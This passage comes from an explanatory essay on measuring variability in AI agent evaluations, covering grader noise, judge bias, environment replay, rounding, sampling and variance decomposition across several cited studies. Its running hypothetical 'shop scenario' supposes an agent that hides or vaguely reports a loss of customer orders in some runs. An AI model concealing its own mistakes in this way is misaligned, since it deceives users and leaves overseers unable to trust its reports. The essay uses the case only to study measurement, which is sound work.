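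The set-ups may not match exactly either. GPT-5.4 is labelled "code-exec" in the regrading test and "thinking-high" in the other test. "Code-exec" describes how the agent calls its tools and "thinking-high" describes how much it reasons, so both could apply to the same agent. Its lowest regraded score, 41.5%, also equals its main result with high reasoning. But two of Kimi's regraded scores, 40.38% and 41.89%, are impossible with the benchmark's 258 tasks. Both are possible with 265 tasks, so the regrading probably used a slightly different set.

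Changes in individual labels would be more informative than changes in the total, because a new pass and a new failure cancel out. If labels vary independently, the standard deviation *s* of the success rate over *N* transcripts is related to the chance *d* that two readings of a transcript disagree:

*d* = 2*Ns*².

With *N* = 265, the two standard deviations imply that the judge changed its label on roughly 3% to 5% of transcripts between readings. These percentages are as uncertain as the standard deviations.

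The judge's bias was much larger than its noise. On the 100 transcripts that the three experts had labelled, four possible judges compared with the experts' majority as follows:

| Grader | Transcripts passed | Successes marked as failures | Failures marked as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of experts | 44% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 40.9% | 3.6% |
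| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 51% | 6.8% | 17.9% |

Gemini misjudged about one transcript in six. Its pass rate is close to the experts' only because it wrongly passed about as many transcripts as it wrongly failed.

When the developers regraded ten agents with Qwen as the judge instead of Claude, every success rate rose by 3 to 12 points. The agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation at least 0.95). Qwen's grades were also 6.8 points higher than Gemini's for agents from the Qwen family, compared with 1.3 points higher for the others.

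Running a biased judge repeatedly does not reveal its bias. Yeadon and colleagues gave five judges deliberately wrong reference solutions to grade against. In the worst cases, all five gave zero marks to a fully correct answer because it did not match the wrong solution.

### Judges that disagree about particular responses

Messing measured noise and disagreement in a single experiment on safety grading. Four models answered 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, producing 141 responses after three were dropped. Three judges then labelled each fixed response as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of the grading instructions at three temperatures and repeated every combination eight times. The resulting 50,760 labels cost about $12.

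Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the largest share of any component. This excludes differences in how strict the judges were overall. Two judges may both call 94% of responses safe but object to different ones. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

That temperature is the judge's, and the tested models had already written their responses, so the result doesn't show how much sampling changes what those models do. It also doesn't show whether a higher temperature makes the judge noisier, because the temperature component measures whether the average label shifts between settings. A judge could label 94% of responses safe at every temperature and still give the same response different labels more often at 1 than at 0. Messing's main analysis assumes that the noise is the same at all three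 settings.

The closest figure to grader noise is the residual, about 28% of the variance, which consists mainly of differences between identical repeated calls. With 94% of labels "safe", the variance of a single label is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056, so the residual variance is about 0.016. The chance that two identical calls disagree would be twice the residual variance, or about 3%. That is near the rate implied by the regrading in *MM-ToolSandBox*, though the tasks and judges were different.

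The 43.9% share is specific to this experiment. In a further comparison, the share was 60.6% with three leading closed models as judges and 28.3% with three open ones, so stronger judges do not necessarily agree more. The share also depends on the statistical model. When Messing analysed the same labels on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, the share attributed to disagreement about particular responses rose to 87%.

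If an evaluator keeps the same judge, this disagreement causes a fixed error in each scenario rather than variation between repeated runs. The judge is too strict in some scenarios and too lenient in others. The disagreement would cause variation between runs if the evaluator changed judges halfway through, or if a company updated the judge model without changing its name.

### Borderline transcripts

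Grader noise is concentrated in a minority of transcripts. In Messing's experiment, the judges agreed on most responses, and the variance came mainly from the roughly 6% where it was debatable whether a refusal was adequate. The residual variance was 0.001 for responses about specialised advice and 0.033 for those about sex crimes, so two identical calls would give different grades about 0.2% of the time on specialised advice and 6.6% on sex crimes. The noise also depends on which model wrote the response. For example, Larsen's grader gave conflicting grades to identical responses far more often when they came from Qwen 2.5 than when they came from Llama 3.1.

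Messing also compared judges with people on 50 responses about political institutions. Nine people decided which country each response favoured, and three judges labelled the same responses under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. The judges matched the human majority every time on the third of the responses whose labels varied least, and 54.6% of the time on the third whose labels varied most.

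Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a grader that splits evenly between two labels must be wrong half the time. The judges' lack of errors on the most stable third is more informative, because they could have been consistently wrong there.

Disagreement between judges predicts mistakes well only for some tasks. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a person who checked the 20% of short answers on which five models disagreed most would catch 59% of the marking error. For essays, choosing which ones to check by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random.

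Noise on borderline transcripts can look like inconsistency in the model. Let *g* be the probability that the judge gives a particular transcript the label 1. For one scenario, the variance of the outcome is

*q*(1 − *q*) = variance of *g* across runs + average of *g*(1 − *g*).

The first term reflects real differences between the transcripts, as the grader reads them, and the second is grader noise. The noise is zero for a transcript that always gets the same label, and largest when *g* = 0.5.

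Suppose the agent in the shop scenario clearly discloses the loss in half of its runs, and the judge always labels these reports 0. In the other half, the agent writes the vague sentence about "additional order records", which the judge labels 1 on half of its readings. The share of 1s is 25%, and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Differences between the agent's reports account for 0.0625 of this, and the judge's inconsistency accounts for the other 0.125, so two-thirds of the measured variance is grader noise.

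A low average rate of noise can hide this. Suppose an evaluation has 100 scenarios, and the model writes the same transcript every time a scenario is run. Ninety of the transcripts are clear, and the judge labels them consistently. The other ten are borderline, and the judge gives each label half the time. If the judge labelled the whole set twice, its labels would differ on only about 5% of transcripts. But if the evaluator runs each scenario five times, each borderline scenario has a 94% chance of getting mixed labels. In about nine scenarios, the model would then appear to misbehave only some of the time, although its behaviour never changed. An evaluator who chose the least stable scenarios for closer study would choose these.

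## How can an experiment tell the sources apart?

An evaluator can measure how much one stage of a run contributes to the variation in results by saving everything that came before it and repeating only that stage many times. The end of the run is the easiest place to start, because an evaluator can regrade a saved transcript without access to the model. Isolating the effect of rounding is harder because it requires control of the server.

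| Experiment | Held fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Grade saved transcripts again | The model's text and the tools' replies | Grader |
| Replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment | The agent's actions | Tools and test machine |
| Rerun the model with one seed and deterministic tools | Random draws, tools | Rounding |
| Rerun it with many seeds, deterministic tools and batch-invariant kernels | Arithmetic, tools | Sampling |
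| Repeat the scenario as usual | Nothing | Everything |

In the third and fourth experiments, the grader must also be a fixed program, or the evaluator has to subtract the grader noise found in the first experiment.

### Regrading 20 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator runs the shop scenario 20 times, and the same judge grades each transcript five times. Twelve transcripts get 0 on every reading, and four get 1 on every reading. The other four each get 1 on three of the five readings. The share of 1s is (4 + 4 × 0.6)/20 = 0.32.

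As before, the variance of a single label is the variance between transcripts plus the average grader variance within a transcript. We can calculate the second part directly from the repeated readings. Each of the four borderline transcripts has the labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6, and the squared distances from that mean add up to 1.2. Dividing by four (one less than the number of readings, because the mean comes from the same labels) gives a variance of 0.30. The other 16 transcripts have no grader variance, so the average is 4 × 0.30/20 = 0.060.

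For the first part, the evaluator takes each transcript's average label and computes the variance of those 20 averages:

(12 × 0.32² + 4 × 0.68² + 4 × 0.28²)/19 = 0.179.

This is slightly too high because each average comes from only five readings, so grader noise adds 0.060/5 = 0.012. Subtracting that leaves a transcript variance of 0.167. The grader's share of the variance is 0.060/(0.060 + 0.167), or about 26%.

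That share depends on only four borderline transcripts. With two borderline transcripts, 13 clear 0s and five clear 1s, the share would be 13%. With seven borderline transcripts, ten clear 0s and three clear 1s, it would be 44%. The same 100 gradings could cover 50 runs twice each, which would give a better estimate of how common borderline transcripts are. Reporting the label from every grading also helps, but *MM-ToolSandBox* gives only totals.

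### Replaying the tools or the actions

There are two ways to separate the environment's effects from the model's. The first is to keep the environment fixed and let the model vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did this with ten simulated tools for tasks such as searching contacts and sending email. Each tool always returned the same output for the same input, so tool randomness could not cause differences between runs. The paper attributes all remaining differences to the model's text generation, though changes in the model companies' servers could also have contributed.

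The second way keeps the agent's actions fixed and lets the environment vary. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. They executed the recorded code again in fresh copies of the apps, without calling a model. They replayed each run twice and counted the replay as faithful if the printed output, the database changes and the test results all matched the original both times.

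With the benchmark's declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed this check. In 25 of the 29 that failed, the first difference was a line of text about when a login token would expire. In the other four, the printed output matched but the databases differed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 runs passed, so random draws inside the environment caused most of the mismatches.

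None of this changed the verdict in the 70 runs that Liu and Lu could replay to the end. But the replays fixed the agent's actions, so they measured only the environment's direct effect on the outcome. A live agent that read a different line of text might have acted differently. Measuring that indirect effect requires letting the model continue from each version of the text.

Restoring a run halfway is difficult because matching outputs can hide different internal states. In one case, Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two reconstructions that had the same printed output, database contents and verdict. The apps gave the same reply but stored different reset codes, because their random number generators had reached different points. In a further test on this case, one reconstruction accepted a login token that the other rejected. An evaluator who resamples a model from the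 middle of a run could mistake such a difference for a change in the model's behaviour. Saving the state of the random number generator would have prevented the difference in reset codes. Preventing the difference in token handling also requires saving the server's list of cancelled tokens, which AppWorld keeps outside its databases.

### Rounding and sampling

Someone who runs an open model can separate the effects of rounding and sampling without changing the temperature, which would also change the rate under study. They can vary only the random draws by using batch-invariant kernels, which keep the arithmetic fixed, and a different seed for each run. Using ordinary kernels with the same seed for every run varies only the arithmetic.

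The formula for transcripts and readings also works for seeds and repeats. The evaluator might choose 50 seeds and run each one five times on a busy server. The variance among runs with the same seed then measures how much rounding changes the outcome. If all five runs of every seed get the same label, rounding has no visible effect on the outcome, even if the runs' wording differs.

A tester who can only send requests to a company's service can't choose the kernels, see the rest of the batch or stop the company from updating its software. Often the tester can't fix the seed either. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the providers it used offered no seed setting. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a reasonable compromise. Its experiments reset the test environment with a seed, pass a seed to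 the provider as well, and log which backend and model answered each request.

An outside tester can measure variation from the grader and the environment separately, but the effects of sampling, rounding and changes in the service remain mixed together. If the service returns token probabilities, the tester can send the same prompt repeatedly and see how much those probabilities change. This would show numerical differences at the first token, but not how often they change an outcome. Testing a similar open model would give a rough estimate of how often that happens, but the points where its top tokens are almost equally likely could be different.

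### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Removing one source of randomness can leave the variance unchanged, because another source can produce all of it. Suppose that in some scenario any small early difference sends the agent down a new path, and that half of all paths lead to an outcome of 1 and the other half to 0. The variance is then 0.25 with sampling alone, with rounding alone, or with both, so removing only one of them doesn't reduce it.

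Even the nested formula gives no unique answer in this case. If the evaluator repeats each seed several times, all of the variance appears within seeds, so rounding seems to cause all of it. If the evaluator could instead save several exact server states and run many seeds in each, all of the variance would appear within server states, and sampling would seem to cause all of it. The parts always add up to the total, but the formula assigns the variance that depends on both sources to whichever source varies while the other is held fixed.

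*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking models to recommend brands, writes total variance as a sum of terms for sampling, prompt wording, model choice and changes over time, plus a term for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In the example above, a similar formula would put the whole 0.25 into the interaction term and nothing into the terms for sampling and rounding.

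An older experiment shows replacement clearly, although it concerns the training of models and not their use. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, with every other source held fixed:

| Free to vary | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
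| Order of the training data | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 |
| Low-level GPU routines | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |

If the four sources had added up independently, the last figure would have been about 0.47, the square root of the sum of the four squares. Each source accounts for 72% to 92% of the observed total variance, and together they account for about 320%. The total is so high because training amplified any difference until its original size no longer mattered. Summers and Dinneen found this by changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, which alone produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined.

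Long agent runs may amplify small differences in the same way. If they do, an evaluator should report, for each source, both the variance when only that source is active and the fall in variance when only that source is removed. A large difference between the two figures is a sign that the sources interact.

### Does similar spread at temperature 0 rule out sampling?

Potatmitis and colleagues ran each of their configurations 30 times. They tested 12 models, as well as ten reasoning strategies that all used GPT-4.1 Nano, on six tasks that ranged from number puzzles to sonnets. For three strategies and three tasks, they also compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The spread of scores was about as wide at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. (Two of the nine combinations always got the same score, so they say nothing about temperature.)

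They conclude that sampling cannot be the dominant source of the variation. The experiment shows that greedy decoding would not make these scores stable, but it doesn't show how much sampling contributed at temperature 0.7, because other sources could have taken its place at temperature 0. These could include rounding and the strategies themselves, some of which make random choices. Fleet of Agents, for example, runs many lines of reasoning and uses random selection to decide which ones to continue.

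Comparing only the spread of results can miss a change in the average. In the SWE-bench results of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.0 points at both *T* = 0 and *T* = 1, but its success rate was 11 points higher at *T* = 1.

A better test for *ReasonBENCH* would keep the temperature at 0.7, fix the seeds of both the model and the strategy, and use batch-invariant kernels. All the variation should then disappear. Letting one source vary at a time would show what variation each can produce alone.

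Potatmitis and colleagues found one change that narrowed the spread of scores. Search strategies use an evaluator, which is part of the agent and separate from the grader of the final answer, to score half-finished solutions and decide which to pursue. In the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, a program can do this evaluation perfectly. Using it in place of the usual evaluator raised the average score of all three search strategies and made their scores more consistent. Errors in the evaluator were therefore one cause of the variation. It is harder to tell how much they contributed, because the average also changed, and the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome depends on its average.

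### What a residual contains

Statistical software can divide the variance in a large set of results into parts without any new experiment. The names of these parts are easy to misread, especially "repeat" and "residual".

In the *ReasonBENCH* analysis, differences between repeats account for only 1.2% of the variance when comparing strategies and 0.6% when comparing models. This "repeat" term measures whether an entire pass through a benchmark went better or worse than the other passes. It misses changes in individual questions that cancel out, so the low percentages don't show that rerunning a question makes little difference.

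In a benchmark of 100 questions, each with an independent 50% chance of a correct answer on every run, all of the variance is within questions. But the total score stays close to 50 out of 100, and the variance in mean score between whole passes is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, or 1% of the total variance. The other 99% would appear as the residual.

The residuals in *ReasonBENCH* are 24.8% and 26.7% of the total variance. The analysis has already accounted for each question, each system and how each system does on each question, so the residuals mostly reflect differences between one system's repeated answers to the same question. *ReasonBENCH* describes them as variance that no observed design factor explains. Within-question variation is therefore closer to a quarter of the total than to 1%. The residuals also include some grader noise, because a language model graded one of the six benchmarks.

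Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separated the model's variation from the judge's by having several judges grade the same conversations. Three models each produced ten conversations for each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, and five judges scored every conversation from 1 to 10. Their model of a score is

score = model's average + scenario effect + generation effect + judge's strictness + residual.

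The generation effect is how much better or worse one conversation is than the model's other conversations on the same question, according to the judges as a group. The estimated variances were:

| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.53 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Generation | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Judge's strictness | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Residual | 1.49 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

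Generation is the smallest component for every model, at 5% to 9% of the total, but one judge's scores could still vary noticeably across repeated conversations. Each judge graded each conversation only once, so the residual mixes random grader noise with lasting disagreements about particular questions or conversations. If one judge scored many GPT-5.2 conversations on one question, the variance could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.64, depending on how much of the residual changes between conversations. Having each judge grade some conversations twice would narrow this range.

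Zhu and colleagues take GPT-5.2's low generation variance as a sign that stronger models give more consistent output. That may be right, but its average score of 8.7 out of 10 also left its scores less room to vary.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that evaluators who use several judges assign them in rotation, so that each grades the same number of conversations. With five gradings per question, this reduced the variance of a model's score by about 30% to 35% compared with picking a judge at random each time. Rotation cancels the differences between the judges but doesn't remove any bias they all share.

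### Shares and amounts

A component's share of the variance can change even when the component does not, because the share also depends on everything else in the data. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, collected in eight languages through three AI services. An automatic classifier scored the tone of each answer. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in these scores, the brand for 1.5% and the residual for 69.3%.

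When Żatuchin left out the answers in English, the share of variance due to language fell to 5.1% and the residual's share rose to 91.3%. The residual variance itself fell by 54%, from 0.029 to 0.013, but the total variance fell even more, so the residual's larger share doesn't mean that the answers became less predictable. The answers in English had received 591 of the 668 negative scores, perhaps because they differed from the other answers or because the sentiment classifier was trained on tweets in English but not in any of the other seven languages.

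The 69.3% also does not measure how much answers vary when someone repeats a question. Only three of the 15 prompts were asked more than once for the same brand, language and service. For the other 12, the analysis cannot separate random variation from interactions, such as one service giving unusually positive answers about one brand.

The same problem affects the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), a measure that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting alongside accuracy:

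ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions).

A value near 1 means an agent's results depend mainly on the question, and a value near 0 means they vary mainly from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test of research and tool use with three levels of difficulty. The last two columns below are calculated from their published figures, and the chance of disagreement is again twice the variance.

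| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance within questions | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 | 19% |

On level 3, two runs of GPT-5 on the same question were about twice as likely to disagree as two runs of GPT-4o, even though Mustahsan and colleagues read GPT-5's higher ICC as a dramatic gain in consistency. GPT-4o failed nearly every level 3 question nearly every time, so its results varied little either between questions or within them, and the ICC depends only on the relative sizes of those two variances. The variance within questions is therefore a better measure of whether an agent will give the same result twice.

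The ICC estimates also fall as the number of runs grows. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but most of it probably comes from their formula. It uses the variance of the questions' averages without subtracting the part due to chance (the step that removed 0.012 in the regrading example), which makes agents look more consistent than they are when there are few runs. Based on their 64-run figures, this omission would inflate the estimate to about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight, close to the 0.43 and 0.34 they report.

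The variance within questions in this study includes more than the model's own variation. The agents searched the live web, a run that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, and o4-mini judged the answers. Mustahsan and colleagues expect the judge's contribution to be minimal but did not measure it.

### Removing something that cannot matter

Before attributing a difference between two experiments to the part that changed, an evaluator needs to know how large a difference would appear if nothing relevant had changed. Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, made this comparison with a system that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Its four agents all use the same Gemma model and run one after another. The first ranks the possible diseases. The other three check the top suggestion, propose a further test and write a summary, but cannot change the ranking.

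Chen removed one of the three later agents at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The score was the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first. The first agent produces that ranking, so in a deterministic system the score would have stayed the same. But it changed by between −1.8 and +2.4 percentage points across six comparisons, because every rerun sampled a new ranking from the first agent at a temperature of 0.3. The largest change occurred when Chen removed the agent that writes the summary, and it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that summaries harm diagnosis.

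Chance alone would produce changes of this size. In the comparison with the −1.8-point change, the first diagnosis went from correct to incorrect for 34 patients and from incorrect to correct for 23, a net loss of 11. If each of these 57 switches was equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the net change would be √57, or about 7.5 patients (1.2 percentage points). A net loss of 11 is therefore unremarkable.

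The simplest version of this null test is to run an unchanged system twice and compare the results as if they came from different systems. If switching to batch-invariant kernels changes a score by 2 points, and two identical runs also differ by 2 points, the experiment has not shown that the kernels affect the score. Six comparisons give only a rough idea of how much identical runs usually differ, particularly since Chen compared three reruns with the same original run each time.

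### Runs that share a server or a day

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that runs are independent. Runs that share something, such as a faulty server or a tool version, may go better or worse together. The observed rates then vary more between sessions than they would if the runs were independent. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*.

If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same session, the variance of the observed rate over *n* runs in that session is

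*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Suppose an agent hides a mistake in 20% of runs on half of all days and in 40% on the other half, perhaps because of how the service behaves. The overall rate is 30%, and the correlation between runs on the same day is small, at 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. An evaluator who does 100 runs on one day would calculate a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points from the usual formula with *q* = 0.3. The true standard error is 11 points, because all 100 runs share the same day. With ten runs on each of ten days, it would be 5.5 points.

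The evaluator could not discover this from the 100 runs alone, because on any one day they look like independent draws with a rate of 20% or 40%. Detecting the problem requires running several separate sessions and recording the time and, if possible, the server for each run.

Two studies report overdispersion in repeated tests of AI systems, meaning that results vary more than they would if runs were independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, examined results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. A *beta-binomial* model, in which the success rate itself varies at random, fitted the results much better than a model with independent runs. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known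 security flaws, also found that a beta-binomial model fitted much better, and concluded that repeated attempts are correlated.

Shared servers or days could explain these results, but so could an agent's strength at particular kinds of task. Both studies start from a Rasch model, which predicts an agent's success rate on a task from only the agent's general ability and the task's general difficulty. Suppose the Rasch model predicts 50% for one agent on one task, but the agent is especially good at that kind of task and really succeeds 90% of the time. Its repeated attempts would then agree far more than the Rasch model predicts, even if every attempt were independent. A beta-binomial model would fit better in that case too.

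An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by running the same agent on the same task repeatedly in each of several sessions. A special talent for the task would raise the success rate equally in every session, whereas a shared fault would make the rate differ between sessions by more than chance would explain.

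## Which of these differences count as the model's behaviour?

An evaluator may find that rounding causes a tenth of the differences between runs but still not know whether to include that tenth in an estimate of how the model behaves. The answer depends partly on what the estimate is for. Calling all the variation "noise" makes the decision harder, because the word has two meanings.

Suppose the agent in the shop scenario tells the user about the lost orders in 30% of runs, and that only the random draw of tokens differs between runs. "Noise" can mean the agent's unpredictability, since nobody can tell in advance which runs will contain the disclosure. It can also mean error in an estimate of the rate. An evaluator who does ten runs has about a 15% chance of seeing at most one disclosure, and would then put the rate at 10% or less. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls from 14.5 percentage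 points to 1.4, but the next run is still just as unpredictable.

Random sampling produces both the model's mixed behaviour and the error in measuring it. The model's disposition is to disclose in 30% of runs and omit in 70%, and because runs vary in this way, ten of them give a poor estimate of those rates. Switching to temperature 0 would shrink the error bar, but it would also remove the mixture that the evaluator wants to measure.

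Researchers who model human decisions formally separate an agent's internal randomness from the errors that arise when an experimenter observes it. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a framework that puts any internal randomness in a model of the agent and observation errors in a separate "data model". In an AI evaluation, the random draw of tokens fits in the agent model and grader noise fits in the data model. Rounding, tool replies and crashes are harder to place, and where they belong depends on how one defines a disposition.

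### The greedy view

On one view, a model's disposition is what it does at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and any variation from sampling is noise. Few researchers defend this view outright, but many experiments imply it. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) used only greedy decoding, "to ensure a more reliable choice of tokens". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer when they are unsure. Its main experiments used greedy decoding for every model except DeepSeek.

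The best argument for the greedy view is that the randomness comes from the decoder, the program that picks each token, rather than from the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a model with fixed weights always computes the same scores for the same text, provided the arithmetic is the same. Randomness enters afterwards, when the decoder picks a token from those scores. They therefore call it imprecise to say that the model itself is random. One could argue that differences caused by the decoder's random choices are likewise not the model's behaviour.

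But greedy decoding is also a rule in that separate program. The network produces a probability for every token, and greedy decoding uses only the highest one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a word with a probability of 45%. A decoder that writes the word 45% of the time matches what the model computed, while one that always writes it over-represents it. The paper adds that choosing the single most probable text makes sense only if an exact match scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Under that scoring, two reports that disclose the loss in different words differ as much as a report that discloses it and one that lies about it.

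As the shop scenario showed, greedy decoding can also miss the most common behaviour, and it can still produce mistakes. GPT-3.5 got the question about Robin Tunney wrong with greedy decoding, although *A Dialectic Pipeline* describes incorrect output as a risk of sampling that greedy decoding avoids.

These objections apply less to the confidence study, because it recorded the probability of every answer option as well as the greedy choice. If a model gives two options 51% and 49%, its greedy answers alone suggest a clear preference, but the probabilities show that it has almost none. Looking only at greedy answers is clearly right when the product people will use also runs at temperature 0.

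### The distribution view

The opposite view treats the whole distribution of actions as the behaviour, given the weights and the stated sampling settings. Joshi and colleagues argue for this view, writing that a language model implements a probability distribution over responses, not a function with one answer. They distinguish three possible meanings of repeatable results: bit-for-bit identical output, the same frequencies of different outputs, and the same meaning in different words. For a disposition, the frequencies matter most. An agent that discloses the loss in 30% of runs on Monday and again on Friday has behaved the same way on both days.

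Joshi and colleagues want the remaining variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than "uncontrolled numeric noise". On this view, variation from rounding counts as measurement error, as does variation from crashes and grading.

A disposition can be a property of the model's weights even though the same weights produce a different distribution of outputs at each sampling temperature. The boiling point of water also depends on air pressure, and it is still a property of water. Because the distribution depends on the settings, there is reason to report them.

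Treating rounding differences as measurement error is a bigger problem, because it assumes there is a correct value that the measurement missed. Exact arithmetic would give one, but nobody runs a large model that way, so users will never see the output it would produce. Batch-invariant kernels give the same result whatever the batch size, but this consistency doesn't make the result correct.

An agent's weights and sampling settings alone do not determine how often it shows a given behaviour. The agent in the shop scenario discloses the loss more often when its database query returns a row count than when the query times out. Anyone who states its disclosure rate has to assume something about how the database responds.

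### The system view

A third view is that behaviour belongs to the whole deployed system, so any difference that appears in use counts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering, where a system has to behave predictably as well as perform well on average. They tested 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench, running each task five times. In a separate test, they deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

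Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate *q* is

(2*q* − 1)² = 1 − 4*q*(1 − *q*),

which they average over tasks. It equals 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs gets 0.16. Within-scenario variation thus becomes a defect that engineers should reduce, whatever its source.

The case for this view is that users bear the consequences of the whole system. If a shop owner never hears about the missing orders, the harm is the same whether the agent or a crash cut the message short. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable when it acts alone. Mustahsan and colleagues also define the agent broadly, to include its tools, and they list retries, time-outs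 and the outside environment among the sources of inconsistency.

However, a rate for a whole system is hard to apply to other systems, and it does not show a developer what to repair. A consistency score can also be higher for worse behaviour. An agent that conceals its mistake in every run would score a perfect 1, while one that conceals it in 70% of runs would score 0.16.

Rabanser and colleagues also depart from the system view in their own experiments. They set the temperature to 0 to exclude variation from sampling, but acknowledge that this may overstate reliability, since deployed agents usually sample. They could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which kept the provider's default and probably did sample. This complicates their main finding, that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. If reasoning models are more common among the newer models,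 then more of the newer models had a source of randomness that many older ones lacked. The effect may be small, since agents on SWE-bench were about as inconsistent at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures.

### What the estimate should cover

*Generalizability theory*, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, helps explain why these views disagree. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. Suppose a pupil writes one essay and one teacher marks it. If the school wants to know how well the pupil writes in general, the choices of topic and teacher are both sources of error. If it only wants to award a prize for that essay, the choice of teacher is still a source of error, but the choice of topic is not.

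In the theory, each such condition is a *facet*. The full range of conditions that a conclusion should cover is the *universe of generalization*, and the average score over that range is the *universe score*. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains for AI, we usually want to know how a model would do with all the questions, judges and occasions we might have used, rather than how it did with one judge on one day.

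Here is a simple case. An evaluator compares the safety scores of many models and tests each of them through the same hosting company. Let σ²ₘ be the variance of the models' true averages over all hosts, and σ²ₘₕ the variance from hosts that suit some models better than others. If the conclusion should hold for any host, the share of the variance that reflects real differences between models is

*G* = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₕ).

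With both variances equal to 4, *G* is 0.5. If customers will only use the tested host, the second variance is also a real difference for them, so it moves into the numerator and *G* becomes 1, even though the data are the same.

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, applies this rule from Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook. Each candidate wrote two essays. A candidate's unusual strength on one essay task counts as error if the two tasks stand for many possible ones, but as part of the candidate's universe score if they are the only tasks of interest. The study also leaves out variation from how researchers divided the data for training and testing, because nobody using the finished scoring system would encounter it. The same reasoning would exclude crashes that occur only on the evaluator's machine.

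The choice can matter a great deal for safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models with four scaffolds and four benchmarks and found a *G* of 0.25 for conclusions meant to hold for other scaffolds and benchmarks. Most of the error arose because different models did well on different benchmarks. For someone interested in only those four benchmarks, these differences would not count as error, and the published figures imply a *G* of roughly 0.9. Both numbers are imprecise because the study included only five models, and the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88.

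*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a related measure, which compares how much a model's ranking of outcomes depends on the method of asking with how much it stays the same across methods. If nearly all the variation depends on the method, the result describes the model and the method together and can't be attributed to the model alone.

Generalizability theory also separates the two meanings of noise. For the agent that discloses its mistake in 30% of runs, the universe score over many random draws is 30%. The distance between a single outcome and 30% is an error in measuring that score, but the 30% itself is not an error. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter compares sampling with test-retest error and recommends reducing it by averaging, which fits the distribution view well. But the chapter goes too far when it concludes that a procedure with different results every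 time cannot be measuring anything about the model, because 1,000 runs measure a 30% rate well even though one run gives little information about it.

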